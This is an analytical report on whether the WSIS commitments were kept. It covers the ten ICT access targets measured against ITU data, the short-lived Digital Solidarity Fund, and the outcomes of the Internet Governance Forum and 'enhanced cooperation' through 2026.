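At Okinawa, eight governments promised a committee and a customs policy, both of which they controlled. The ten targets in the Geneva Plan of Action were far larger, covering villages, schools, museums and government offices. The last was for more than half of the world's people to have access to ICTs.

Earlier drafts set firmer targets than the final Plan of Action. A preparatory paper for the World Summit on the Information Society (2003) proposed connecting all villages by 2010, with wireless coverage for 90 per cent of the world's population by that year and for everyone by 2015. A September draft from the World Summit on the Information Society (2003) set deadlines of 2005 for universities, 2010 for secondary schools and 2015 for primary schools, in square brackets because delegations had not yet agreed on them. A revised version from the World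 Summit on the Information Society (2003) dropped the separate dates and changed "all villages" to "villages". The final Plan of Action keeps the looser wording, with a single date of 2015 and no target for wireless coverage.

### The results in 2014

The last assessment before the deadline was the ITU's *Final WSIS Targets Review* (2014). The Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a group of mostly UN agencies, produced it under the ITU's coordination. The table below draws on the ITU's concluding chapter and its launch press release, *World Summit on the Information Society up for ten-year review* (2014). Most of the figures date from 2012 or 2013.

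| Target | Finding in 2014 | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Villages and community access points | Good progress on phones, little on the internet | Over 70% of rural households had a phone in most countries with data |
| 2. Schools, colleges and universities | Wide gaps between countries | Close to 100% of schools online in rich countries, under 10% in many of the poorest |
| 3. Research centres | Significant progress, but not in every country | Typically 100% had broadband where data existed |
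| 4. Libraries, museums, post offices, archives | Mixed, with little data | Nearly all public libraries had broadband in almost half of 30 countries |
| 5. Hospitals and health centres | Good progress for hospitals, less for health centres | Almost 80% of responding countries had connected at least three-quarters of their hospitals |
| 6. Government departments | Uneven | All 193 UN members had a central government website |
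| 7. School curricula | Mixed | In most countries with data, under 10% of teachers had training to teach basic computer skills |
| 8. Radio and television for all | Good progress, not universal | About 80% of households had a television, but only 42% in Africa |
| 9. All languages online | Good progress, unreliable data | English fell from 46% of Wikipedia articles in 2003 to 15% in 2013 |
| 10. Access for over half of humanity | Met by phone, missed by internet | 96 mobile subscriptions per 100 people; 39% of people online |

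The world fully achieved none of the first nine targets. Governments came closest to meeting part of the sixth, which only required each of them to have a website, but 173 countries already had one in 2003. The results probably look better than they should because, according to the ITU, well-connected countries were more likely to send in data. Only 30 countries supplied figures on libraries and 22 on national archives. On the other hand, the reviewers took the first target to mean all villages, although the negotiators had removed the word "all".

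### Half of humanity, by several measures

Only the tenth target includes a number. Governments wanted more than half the world's inhabitants to have access to ICTs "within their reach", but they did not say which technologies counted or how close they had to be.

On the loosest reading, the world had met the target of putting ICTs within reach of more than half its people before governments agreed to it. *World Telecommunication Development Report 2003* (Minges, Gray and Magpantay, 2003), which the ITU prepared for the Geneva summit, counted radio as an ICT and reported that more than half of households in most developing countries owned a radio. Newer technologies were also within reach of many people who did not use them. In Mexico, almost 70 per cent of the population could get online in 2002, chiefly through internet cafés, but only about 10 per cent did. In South Africa, 96 per cent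 of people lived within range of a mobile signal, according to the ITU's *Measuring access to ICTs* (2003).

In *Target 10* (2010), a chapter of a mid-term review, the ITU's statisticians chose a stricter reading and decided to count mobile phones and the internet. They rejected signal coverage as a measure because a signal does not give access to someone without a phone. They also suggested adding the words "and make use of them" to the target, and the Partnership did so in 2011. The organisations that graded the target therefore changed its wording eight years after governments agreed to it.

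For the final verdict, the ITU's *Target 10* (2014) used five measures.

| Measure | Latest result | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile subscriptions | 96 per 100 people in 2013 | Yes, since 2008 |
| Households with a phone | Over 80% in most of the 27 countries with data | Yes, in most |
| People using a mobile phone | Over 50% in all 44 countries with data | Yes, where measured |
| People using the internet | 39% in 2013 | No |
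| Households with internet access | 41% in 2013 | No |

Subscription counts can overstate or understate how many people use mobile phones. Panama had 187 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, but only 76 per cent of its people used a mobile phone, because many users had more than one SIM card. Malawi had only 26 subscriptions per 100 people, but 36 per cent of its households had a phone, because people shared them. With 96 subscriptions per 100 people worldwide, more than half of humanity very probably used a mobile phone by 2013, even allowing for a lot of double counting. The surveys that would confirm this covered few of the poorest countries.

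The internet result was clearly a miss. About 31 per cent of people in developing countries were online in 2013, and 8 per cent in the least developed. The share worldwide was growing by about 3 points a year, which would have taken it to 45 per cent by the end of 2015. (In its concluding chapter the ITU forecast nearly 50 per cent by the end of 2014 from the same growth rate, which gives only 42.)

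The world met the tenth target as written, since a mobile phone is an ICT and most people had one within reach. But a government that had promised an "information society" would have struggled to argue that a basic phone was enough. The ITU itself wrote in 2010 that a country doesn't have an information society if most of its citizens are offline.

### Why the targets had little force

The governments at Geneva called for a way of measuring progress but specified indicators only for community connections and gender, according to the ITU (2010). The ITU's *World Telecommunication/ICT Development Report 2010*, the mid-term review, was the first worldwide check of the ten targets, five years before the deadline. Governments still had no agreed set of indicators. The Partnership published a list of 52 in 2011 and sent countries its questionnaire in 2013. Late monitoring was common among the declarations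 of this period.

A target can put pressure on a minister only if someone knows about it. The ITU reports that policy-makers' awareness of the targets stayed fairly low until at least 2010, and that the benefits it expects from targets, such as public attention and more investment, "were not fully realized".

The wording of the targets also caused trouble. "Village" has no international definition, so the ITU measured rural areas instead. Statisticians had no part in choosing the targets, and some turned out to be almost impossible to measure. No country data existed, for example, on how far hospitals used computers to manage patients' records. The ITU also could not establish how the negotiators had chosen their list, which included museums but not businesses. The Partnership proposed an eleventh target for businesses and reported on it in 2014, although the summit had never agreed to it.

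Data were scarcest for the countries with the greatest need. Malawi was the only one of the UN's least developed countries with recent figures on household phones, so a lack of progress in the others would not have shown up in those figures.

The Millennium Development Goals, the UN's 2015 targets on poverty, health and education, show that governments knew how to monitor targets better. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for annual progress reports on those goals, and an expert group worked on the indicators from 2002. The group's list already included two of the five measures for the tenth WSIS target, household phones and internet use.

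### The trend before and after Geneva

If the targets worked, the internet should have spread faster after 2003. The table shows the ITU's estimates of the share of people online, except for the 2005 figure, which is the UN General Assembly's. The 2020 and 2025 figures are from the ITU's *Statistics* page, and the newest is from the ITU (2026).

| Year | People online (% of world population) | Average yearly rise since the previous row (points) |
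|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 6.5 | |
| 2003 | about 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 2005 | just over 15 | about 1.4 |
| 2009 | 26 | about 2.7 |
| 2013 | 39 | about 3.3 |
| 2020 | 60 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 74 | 2.8 |
| 2026 | 76 | 2.0 |

The simplest test of the summit's effect is to extend the earlier trend in a straight line. At 2 points a year, the share of the world's population online would have risen from 12.5 per cent in 2003 to 32.5 per cent in 2013. The actual figure was 39 per cent, which is 6.5 points higher, or about 460 million more people. A supporter of WSIS might credit the summit with some of that difference.

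But the years before the summit were unusually poor. The ITU reported in 2002 that the growth of mobile phones and the internet had stopped accelerating in 2001, when share prices fell and many new telecom companies started losing money. Later growth therefore looks better when compared with a trend based on those years.

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to adopt them, so a straight line is also the wrong shape for projecting their growth. One way to allow for this is to project the ratio of people online to people offline. That ratio was about 1 to 14 in 2000 and 1 to 7 in 2003, so it doubled in three years. If it had kept doubling every three years, 59 per cent of humanity would have been online in 2013, 20 percentage points more than actually were.

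So the same figures can make the summit look helpful or harmful, depending on the curve. They are also rough. Minges and colleagues found that when Peru, Thailand, Mexico and Jamaica first surveyed their internet users, they counted 1.5 to 2.4 times as many as had been estimated. An error of that size in a few large countries could account for the whole 6.5 points. The table does show that nothing changed suddenly in 2003. Growth was slow in the two years after Geneva and fastest between 2009 and 2013, when mobile broadband rose from 9 subscriptions per 100 people to 30.

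The target that the negotiators dropped provides a better test. Drafters had wanted wireless networks to cover 90 per cent of the world's population by 2010. The ITU's report that year put mobile coverage at close to 90 per cent, so phone companies had roughly met the target even though governments had not adopted it. Rural coverage rose from 40 per cent in 2003 to almost three-quarters in 2008, and in rural Africa from 20 per cent to just over 50.

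Schools remained on the list, and because governments run most of them, a government promise should have made the most difference there. Yet in many of the poorest countries, fewer than one school in ten was online by the final review. The comparison with other targets isn't entirely fair, because a school needs electricity, computers and trained teachers as well as a signal. Still, progress was slower where a ministry had to pay than where companies could sell something.

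The data for the ninth target, on languages, go back further. English speakers made up an estimated 80 per cent of internet users in 1996, 35 per cent in 2004 and 27 per cent in 2011. Most of that decline came before the Plan of Action was a year old.

The ITU itself gives the summit little credit for the mobile boom. It cites competition between phone companies, which 90 per cent of countries allowed by 2009, and a shared technical standard, GSM, which carried four in five mobile subscriptions. Prepaid billing let people without a bank account or regular income buy a few minutes at a time. At Zain, a Kuwaiti company operating in 15 African countries, over 99 per cent of subscriptions were prepaid. Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and ZTE sharply reduced the cost of building a network. The first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991 and prepaid billing arrived in 1996, so both were spreading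 well before governments met in Geneva.

### The case that the targets helped

The best argument for the summit rests on the long list of policies that its Plan of Action included alongside the targets. Governments at the World Summit on the Information Society agreed that they should support "an enabling and competitive environment" for investment in networks and adopt "pro-competitive" regulation. The ITU credits those policies with the mobile boom. If the Plan persuaded just a few large countries to open their markets sooner, it could have brought millions of people online even if no minister ever looked at the targets.

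Morocco and Viet Nam show how much government policy could achieve. In Morocco, the share of people online rose from 2 per cent in 2002 to almost a quarter in 2008. Maroc Telecom, which the state partly owned, cut its internet prices four times between 2005 and 2008, under pressure from competitors and a rule requiring it to give other internet providers access to its network. In Viet Nam, the share rose from 3.8 per cent in 2003 to 24.4 per cent in 2008. The government built the network through state-owned firms, allowed them to compete to a degree, and extended telephone service to all of the country's roughly 9,000 communes. Both countries' gains were well above the world average.

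However, the ITU does not attribute Morocco's or Viet Nam's success to WSIS. Morocco wanted to attract software work from abroad and had four undersea cables to connect to. Viet Nam had made ICT a key industry, and its economy had grown by over 5 per cent a year for two decades. Most other countries had introduced competition when they launched their GSM networks, so the Plan recommended something many of them were already doing. The G8 had given similar advice at Okinawa.

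The summit's influence on statistics is easier to trace. The Partnership formed in 2004, months after the governments at Geneva had called for comparable indicators, and its members later produced the framework, the questionnaire and the final review to follow up the targets. Without WSIS, the ITU would still have counted phones and internet users, as it had for years, but it probably would not have asked dozens of countries how many of their post offices had broadband. The work was useful but came too late to affect what most governments did before 2015.

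The ITU led the preparations for the summit and wrote much of both reviews, so it had good reason to present the targets as a success. Its conclusion that they attracted little attention is therefore fairly strong evidence that they had little effect. A proper test would compare countries that wrote the targets into their national plans with similar countries that did not.

Governments partly implemented the ten targets. They went online and, where data exist, connected most hospitals and research centres, but in poorer countries they left many schools unconnected and most teachers untrained. Phone and internet use would probably have grown about as much without the targets. The summit may have made a small difference in particular countries, through regulation or a ministry that used the Plan to argue for money.

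### Who is online now

The share of the world's people using the internet passed half about three years after the deadline. The ITU estimated in December 2018 that just over half would be online by the end of that year. The share then jumped to 60 per cent in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

At the time of the December 2025 review, the ITU estimated that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were not. The UN General Assembly's text for that review is inconsistent. In one paragraph governments regret that a third of the world's population still has no internet access, and four paragraphs later they welcome the fact that 74 per cent use the internet. The ITU has since lowered its 2025 estimate of those offline to 2.1 billion, and in November 2026 it put the number at 2 billion.

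In 2026, 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, but still only 32 per cent in low-income countries do. The low-income figure at the 2025 review was 23 per cent. A rise of nine points in one year is implausibly fast, so revised estimates probably explain part of it.

Most people who are offline now live within reach of the internet but do not use it. The same distinction between reach and use allowed two verdicts on the tenth target. About 97 per cent of people live within range of at least a 3G mobile network, which can carry the internet. Even if everyone outside that range is offline, some 1.7 billion people within it do not go online. One reason is cost. A basic mobile broadband plan costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the typical country, but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries, three times the level that the ITU treats as affordable. The Geneva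 targets included no money to lower such prices.

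## The Digital Solidarity Fund and the promise of money

The governments at Geneva attached no money to their ten targets because they could not agree on who should pay. Funding had been the hardest subject in the negotiations, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fund to finance African ICTs is put on ice* (2003). Abdoulaye Wade, the president of Senegal, wanted a worldwide fund to pay for technology in poorer countries. His campaign led to the Digital Solidarity Fund, which opened in 2005, raised about $6.4 million and closed in 2009. Governments had agreed to very little, which makes it harder to call this a broken promise.

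### Wade's proposal and its opponents

*Evolution of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (Kapya and Jaston, 2017) traces the idea of "digital solidarity" to a 1996 conference in Geneva on new technologies for Africa. Wade asked the UN General Assembly for a world technology fund in June 2002. The following February he took the idea to a preparatory meeting for the summit, speaking on behalf of developing countries.

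*Financing the Information Society in the South* (Accuosto and Johnson, 2004) describes the version of the fund that Senegal presented that December. People buying a personal computer, a program or network equipment could choose to give a dollar, and people using international communications could give a US cent. A foundation would manage the money and publish its accounts online. Its council would have 15 members, one each from government, business and civil society for every region.

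African governments supported the plan, as did Brazil, China, India and most other developing countries. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland opposed it. *Digital Fund to be Considered Later* (Jaura, 2003) reported that donors were cutting their budgets and did not want another global fund. They preferred to redirect existing aid, according to Swissinfo's *Poor countries push for more technology funding*, and to keep to the Monterrey Consensus, a 2002 UN agreement on paying for development.

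The donors' objection was reasonable, since a new fund has to pay for an office and staff before it can buy computers. But donors were giving far less aid than the UN had asked for, on average less than 0.3 per cent of national income against a target of 0.7 per cent set three decades earlier.

Japan and the EU resisted every mention of the fund until 9 December 2003, the day before the World Summit on the Information Society. The EU then accepted a reference to a "voluntary" fund, according to Isis International's *Digital Solidarity Fund on hold till 2005*. In the summit's Plan of Action, governments asked for a UN task force to review existing sources of finance by the end of 2004, after which they would consider "the effectiveness, the feasibility and the creation of a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund". Wade told reporters that Africa's objective had "largely been achieved", which the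 Mail & Guardian treated as making light of a failure.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) chaired the task force, which worked for two months. Its members looked only at existing sources of finance and declined to study new ones, according to ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* (2005). This disappointed the Fund's supporters but matched the wording of the task force's mandate. One member, William Currie of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, also blamed the governments of Senegal and Brazil. He said they had brought no sustained arguments or data to support a full international fund.

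According to GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide*, the task force's most important finding was that public money was vital to closing the digital divide. Donors had been withdrawing from telecommunications since the early 1990s as private investors moved in, and those investors had little reason to serve remote areas. When governments discussed the task force's report in February 2005, the G8 countries again refused to commit new money. Ghana and the EU worked out a compromise under which governments would "welcome" the Fund. Latin American and Caribbean governments hesitated to do even that, because they could not see how the Fund would work or help their region.

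### A foundation in Geneva and a 1 per cent clause

Wade had already set up the Fund on 12 December 2003, the last day of the Geneva summit, with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the president of the Italian province of Turin. It opened on 14 March 2005 as a private foundation under Swiss law. The founders set aside 60 per cent of its money for the least developed countries, 30 per cent for other developing countries, and 10 per cent for richer countries and those moving from communism to a market economy. The money was for community projects, and the rules excluded major infrastructure.

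The founders had also replaced Wade's consumer donations with a levy on public purchasing, which they called the "Geneva Principle". A public authority that adopted it would add a clause to its calls for bids on computers and other technology, requiring the winning company to pay 1 per cent of the contract's value to the Fund out of its profit. A company that made a profit of $100,000 on a $1 million contract would pay $10,000, a tenth of its profit. Bidders could have raised their prices to cover the payment, so taxpayers might have paid some of it.

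Alain Clerc, the Fund's executive secretary, said in February 2005 that about 120 local governments had committed to the clause. ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*, last updated that October, names only two: the city of Geneva, which had applied it since January, and the Swiss town of Delémont, which had promised to apply it.

Most of the early money came as gifts and pledges, which the ITU also lists.

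| Contributor | Amount given or pledged by the launch period |
|---|---|
| Senegal | US$500,000 |
| City of Geneva | US$395,000 |
| City of Lyon | €368,000 |
| Nigeria | €500,000 |
| Algeria | US$500,000 |
| France | €300,000 |
| Morocco, Equatorial Guinea, Kenya | €300,000 each |
| Ghana | €280,000 |
| Paris, Lille, Rhône-Alpes, Piedmont, the Basque region and the intergovernmental agency of French-speaking countries | €300,000 each |

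The total is about €5.2 million, or $6.9 million at the exchange rate of March 2005. Seven African governments account for nearly half of it. France was the only G8 government on the list and pledged the same amount as Kenya. The Swiss government, whose foreign minister praised the Fund at the opening ceremony, had not decided whether to contribute, according to Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity*.

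In almost four years the Fund raised an estimated $6.4 million, according to the South Centre's *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*. That is slightly less than its supporters had given or pledged around the time of the launch. Either many never paid what they had pledged, or the 1 per cent clause, which was supposed to provide steady income, brought in almost nothing.

### What one large donor would have added

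If public bodies in one rich country had signed $10 billion of technology contracts a year, with the clause in every contract, the Fund would have received $100 million a year. The $10 billion is an assumed figure, equal to half a per cent of a $2 trillion economy, roughly the size of France's at the time. At that rate, the Fund would have taken in $6.4 million in less than four weeks and $400 million in four years.

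The conclusion does not depend much on the $10 billion assumption. With only $160 million of contracts a year, about a sixtieth of that figure, this one country would still have raised $6.4 million over four years at one per cent. That equals the Fund's total from all its real contributors over the same period.

Even so, $100 million a year would have been small compared with the World Bank's roughly $1.5 billion. The Fund attracted no large donors, and it needed several to make a noticeable difference to the digital divide.

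### The end of the Fund

The Fund supported distance teaching and remote medical care in Africa, Asia and Latin America, along with the reuse of old computers. It displayed about 111 projects at the Tunis summit, according to APC. But by late 2008 its leaders had fallen out. Wade and the Fund's new president complained about the executive secretary's management and doubted that the 1 per cent clause could ever work. They wanted to move the Fund to Africa and have it manage projects directly.

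An assembly in Lyon that November reached no agreement. A second assembly, in Bamako on 27 January 2009, ordered an independent audit and put Wade in charge of arranging it. According to an online petition to save the Fund, the secretariat had closed on 26 January, the day before the Bamako meeting. Daniel Pimienta, who represented Latin American and Caribbean civil society on the board, wrote in April that the audit had apparently not begun and that the cash would last only until the next assembly. He feared that the Fund would "just fade out". According to GISWatch, the Fund closed in 2009.

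Pimienta put the money invested at about €6 million, or roughly $8 million, a substantial part of it from developing countries. The South Centre's figure is lower, and one of the two sources may have confused currencies. Either amount was tiny for a worldwide fund.

### Why it failed

The South Centre blames the lack of northern donors and a non-binding financing method. The financing was indeed non-binding, but that does not explain much by itself. A binding levy would have needed the consent of the same governments that had opposed even mentioning a voluntary one. Poorer countries also contributed without any obligation, and Senegal, Nigeria and Algeria each promised more than France.

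Charles Geiger, a former official of the summit's secretariat, also criticised the fund's running costs in his reply to Pimienta on the same mailing list, titled *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (Geiger, 2009). He wrote that one of the main mistakes had been to set up a private foundation in Geneva with an administration on Swiss salaries. He added that the secretariat had spent heavily on publicising the 1 per cent clause, "without big success". An income of €6 million over four years is €1.5 million a year, and if ten employees had cost €100,000 each, they would have used up two-thirds of it.

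High costs explain why so little money reached projects, but not why so little came in, because the large donors had refused to contribute before the Fund hired anyone. Their absence is the most convincing explanation for the low income, and the worked example suggests how much it mattered. Better management might have kept a small charity going, but it could not have produced the worldwide fund that Wade had proposed.

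Geiger also insisted that the summit had never created the Fund. He wrote that a group from Geneva had set it up with Wade, in parallel with the summit, because governments did not want a new fund with a heavy administration. UN News' *Fund for community computer projects launched in Geneva* had listed it among the results of the summit's first phase, and many people remembered it that way. Geiger is right about its origin, but the governments bear some responsibility for the confusion, since they associated themselves with the Fund without paying for it.

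### What Tunis promised

In the 26-paragraph financing chapter of the Tunis Agenda, governments at the World Summit on the Information Society recognised that poorer countries lacked money for networks and training, and recommended improvements to existing sources of finance. They encouraged development banks and donors "to consider" giving more, but the chapter names no sum, donor or date. The nearest they came to promising an action of their own was to "endeavour to engage in a proactive dialogue" on the social responsibility of multinational companies.

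Paragraph 28 of the Tunis Agenda, on the Fund, begins "We welcome", which the Toronto researchers would not count as a commitment. Governments added that the Fund would "complement existing mechanisms", which described its role but did not require anyone to finance it. Two months earlier, at a UN summit in New York, they had encouraged voluntary contributions without saying who should make them. Governments therefore made no promise to the Fund in the Tunis Agenda that they could later break.

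Governments had promised somewhat more at Geneva. They committed to a review of existing finance, with a deadline, and carried it out. The task force reported, and governments considered the Fund. They also wrote that developed countries "should increase their efforts" to provide money for ICT in poorer ones, but did not say how much.

Later figures suggest that donors ignored the request. Development banks put only about 1 per cent of their commitments to low- and middle-income countries into ICT between 2012 and 2016, around $5 billion, according to a study cited by GISWatch. That is about $1 billion a year, less than the World Bank alone had reported in 2001, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of project.

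Rich governments have been willing to pay into a shared fund for digital development. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership has raised $50 million since 2017, mainly from them, about eight times what the Digital Solidarity Fund collected. It pays for research and technical advice, and its donors hold much of the voting power at the Bank. So in the earlier dispute they probably objected to the kind of fund as well as the cost.

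### The 2025 task force

The same dispute returned at the General Assembly's review in December 2025. Developing countries, negotiating as the G77, wanted new financial mechanisms. The United States opposed new mechanisms, while the EU and others wanted better use of existing ones, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). Governments settled on a task force, as they had in 2003.

In paragraph 67 of their resolution, which ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* reproduces, governments invited the ITU to set up an "internal task force" of UN bodies "within existing resources". The task force is to assess the gaps in finance for digital development and make "concrete recommendations". Its report is due in 2027 at the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where governments will consider it. They also invited the task force to monitor financial commitments, which was not part of the 2003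 mandate.

The task force was slow to start. In February 2026 the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), which coordinates the UN's digital work, asked its members for volunteers (UNGIS, 2026). By 22 June the task force formally existed but had not yet met, according to the WSIS Forum's *Sustainable financing for digital development* (2026). Its three priorities were to break down the evidence on financing gaps by country, map existing sources of money, and produce practical recommendations. By early December UNGIS listed 29 members from 24 bodies, including the World Bank and the OECD, but had published no report from them.

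APC regretted that the new body would not include civil society and would not explicitly include governments or financial institutions. Two of its members are from the World Bank, which partly answers the objection about financial institutions. The new body has narrower civil society representation than the earlier task force, on which APC had a seat.

*Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (IT for Change, 2026) reports that Yu Ping Chan of UNDP cited the Digital Solidarity Fund as a mechanism that did not succeed. She described it as a Tunis Agenda fund for public infrastructure, but its rules excluded major infrastructure, and governments at Tunis had only welcomed the fund.

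Poorer governments have little money of their own for digital development. Speakers at the June meeting said that Nigeria's foreign debt payments were 18 times the budget of its digital economy ministry, and Kenya's were 45 times its ICT budget. Both countries had pledged money to the Fund in 2005. The speakers broadly agreed that the task force should build on existing institutions rather than create new ones, which is also the American position. The 2027 report will therefore probably recommend better use of existing money, as the task force before the Tunis summit did.

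## Two promises on governing the internet: a forum and "enhanced cooperation"

In the financing chapter of the Tunis Agenda, governments committed to almost nothing. In the next chapter, on internet governance, they made two promises and asked the UN Secretary-General to carry them out in the first half of 2006. He was to convene a discussion forum and start a process of "enhanced cooperation" among governments. The forum has met every year since, while governments still disagree about what enhanced cooperation means. The same governments made both promises in the same text on 18 November 2005, so differences in signatories or political climate can't explain why the results differ.

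### The American role in 2005

Both promises came out of a dispute over a small file called the root zone. It lists every ending an internet address can have, such as .com or .fr, and the computers that hold the records for each ending. If a country's ending disappeared from the file, people elsewhere would soon lose access to the websites and email addresses under it.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, received and checked each request to change the file. The US Department of Commerce then authorised the change, and Verisign, an American company, edited and distributed the file. ICANN did its part under a contract with the department to perform the "IANA functions", named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which had done the work before ICANN existed. The functions also include handing out blocks of the numerical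 addresses that computers use.

The United States is not known to have used its power to approve changes to the list to cut off a country, but no other government had that power. In August 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain ending for pornography, after conservative groups in the United States complained, and ICANN put off its decision. Critics of the arrangement now had an example of American domestic politics affecting the worldwide list.

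In 1998, the year ICANN began work, the US Commerce Department expected to hand the naming system over to the private sector by the autumn of 2000. On 30 June 2005 it announced instead that it would keep authorising changes to the root zone.

Two weeks later, a UN working group published its report. The Secretary-General had set up the group after the Geneva summit. Its 40 members agreed that governments, companies and civil society had no place to discuss internet policy together, and they recommended a forum. They could not agree on who should oversee ICANN, so they described four options, ranging from a new intergovernmental council to no new body. The negotiators for Tunis therefore started with an agreed proposal for a forum but none for oversight.

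Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted governments to share control. In late September the European Union moved towards them by proposing a "new cooperation model" in which governments would set principles for the naming system. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, wrote to the British government, which held the EU presidency, urging it to reconsider. Negotiators settled on a text the night before the summit opened.

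### Wording that suited both sides

In the Tunis Agenda, governments at the World Summit on the Information Society included language that supported both the American position and that of its critics. They recognised that the existing arrangements, with private companies leading the daily work, "have worked effectively", but also that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". In paragraph 63 they agreed that countries should not be involved in decisions about one another's country-code domains, such as .fr.

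The main compromise is in paragraph 69, where governments called for "enhanced cooperation" that would let all of them take part "on an equal footing" in international public policy on the internet. They excluded day-to-day technical matters, but only those "that do not impact on international public policy issues".

The United States could read the promise of "enhanced cooperation" as leaving its role unchanged. It could argue that authorising a change to the root zone is a routine technical act, which the text excludes, and that only existing cooperation can be "enhanced". Iran or Brazil could answer that control over the world's list of address endings is plainly a matter of public policy, so the exclusion does not apply, and that governments cannot be on an equal footing while one of them alone authorises every change.

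In paragraph 71, governments asked the Secretary-General to start the process towards enhanced cooperation by the end of March 2006. In the next sentence they wrote that "relevant organizations", which they did not name, should start one and report on their performance each year. The promise of a forum, in paragraphs 72 to 78, is much easier to check.

| | Forum | Enhanced cooperation |
|---|---|---|
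| Who must act | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General and unnamed "relevant organizations" |
| Deadline | A meeting by the second quarter of 2006 | A start by the end of the first quarter of 2006 |
| What they must produce | A meeting with a mandate of 12 points | A "process towards" cooperation, and principles on public policy |
| Practical support | Greece offered to host | None |
| Sign of completion | The meeting takes place | None |

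Both promises name an official and a deadline, so those features cannot explain why their outcomes differed. The Secretary-General could convene a meeting without anyone settling the dispute about the United States, but to carry out enhanced cooperation he had to decide what the term meant, and any decision would have taken a side in that dispute.

### The forum from Athens to Nairobi

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens from 30 October to 2 November 2006. That was four months after the deadline in paragraph 72 but within the looser one in paragraph 82, where governments welcomed Greece's offer to host a meeting "no later than 2006".

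Governments set up the forum as a temporary body and asked the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether it should continue. The General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. The forum needed only three renewals in twenty years, and the Assembly can put a disputed text to a vote, whereas the customs ban needed frequent renewals by consensus.

The forum came up for its third renewal in the December 2025 review. Afnic, which runs the .fr domain, reports that governments twice rejected a draft of the whole resolution, the first time over several dozen paragraphs, before the president of the UN General Assembly intervened. The forum's future was not the main difficulty, and CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* describes broad support for keeping it. On 17 December the Assembly made it "a permanent forum of the United Nations".

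By then the forum had grown well beyond a single meeting. According to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), over 9,000 people took part in the twentieth meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, in person or online, and it had more than 260 sessions. Working groups on particular subjects continue between the yearly meetings. The next meeting, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, is the first since the forum became permanent, and its published schedule lists 359 sessions (IGF, 2026).

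The forum has no power to decide anything. In paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, governments gave it "no oversight function" and barred it from day-to-day operations of the internet, but allowed it to make recommendations "where appropriate". IGF's *About the Internet Governance Forum* explains that it adopts no resolutions and that since 2017 its organisers have published "Messages", which sum up the main points of the discussions. All sides in the oversight dispute could attend without giving anything up, which is probably the main reason the forum has survived. Governments have since chosen a similar format for the UN's dialogue on AI.

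### A small and uncertain budget

The host country pays most of the cost of each yearly meeting. A trust fund of voluntary contributions pays for the secretariat, the work between meetings and some participants' travel. The IGF's donor list shows contributions of $573,144 for 2006, $2.16 million for 2025 and about $20 million over the twenty years. That averages about $1 million a year, less than the Digital Solidarity Fund raised in each of its four years. The forum could survive on so little because it needed only a few staff and a government willing to host.

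Finland has given the most, $2.7 million, followed by the European Commission with $2.6 million. The American government has given $700,000, all of it in 2013 and 2014. The governments of China, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia do not appear on the list, although India and Saudi Arabia have each hosted a meeting, which can cost far more than a donation.

ICANN is the third-largest donor, with nearly $1.6 million. Governments were arguing about oversight of ICANN in 2005, and it now helps to pay for the forum where they discuss the issue. In May 2026 its board approved another $1 million. BTW Media's *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme* reports that ICANN wanted the money to go only to running the secretariat and not to a proposed advocacy role. The same article finds no proof that donors have bought conclusions, though the forum reaches few of them.

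Lack of money has limited the work more clearly. UN officials planned for about $2.8 million a year between 2017 and 2025, but the forum spent only $0.8 million to $1.2 million a year from 2020 to 2023, less than half the plan. In 2025 it spent $1.9 million. Even then, the secretariat could support only four working groups between meetings, though there was demand for more.

Becoming permanent has not solved the forum's funding problem. On the day of the decision, UN officials told the Assembly that the department hosting the forum would need about $1.27 million for the new tasks, including six posts, subject to the UN having the cash (Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025)). Participants at an expert meeting in April 2026 expected the UN's regular budget to cover only part of the forum's costs, with voluntary money paying for most of the staff, premises and activities (UN Department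 of Economic and Social Affairs' *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026)). The regular budget fell from about $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, according to CircleID's *The First Casualty*. Voluntary donors may now feel less need to give, since the forum can no longer expire, although Germany contributed nearly $1.2 million at the start of 2026.

### Whether the forum changed anything

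The IGF says it "has shaped decisions taken throughout the world", but it does not name one. At the April 2026 meeting, twenty years after Athens, the experts were still recommending that the forum develop indicators of its impact. Two people close to the forum, Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen, argue in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* that it now has to show its relevance and get its work taken up in policy. Supporters would probably not need to make that case if the forum had a strong list of results.

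The best evidence of the forum's influence is how many others have copied it. By February 2026 its secretariat recognised over 178 national, regional and youth forums, which run themselves on the same principles. Many bring together officials, companies and campaigners in countries where they might otherwise seldom meet. Finding out whether laws or prices changed as a result would require studying particular countries.

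The forum has also given a hearing to some people who would not otherwise have had one. In 2025 it paid for 130 people, mostly from poorer countries, to attend its yearly meeting, though they made up under 2 per cent of participants.

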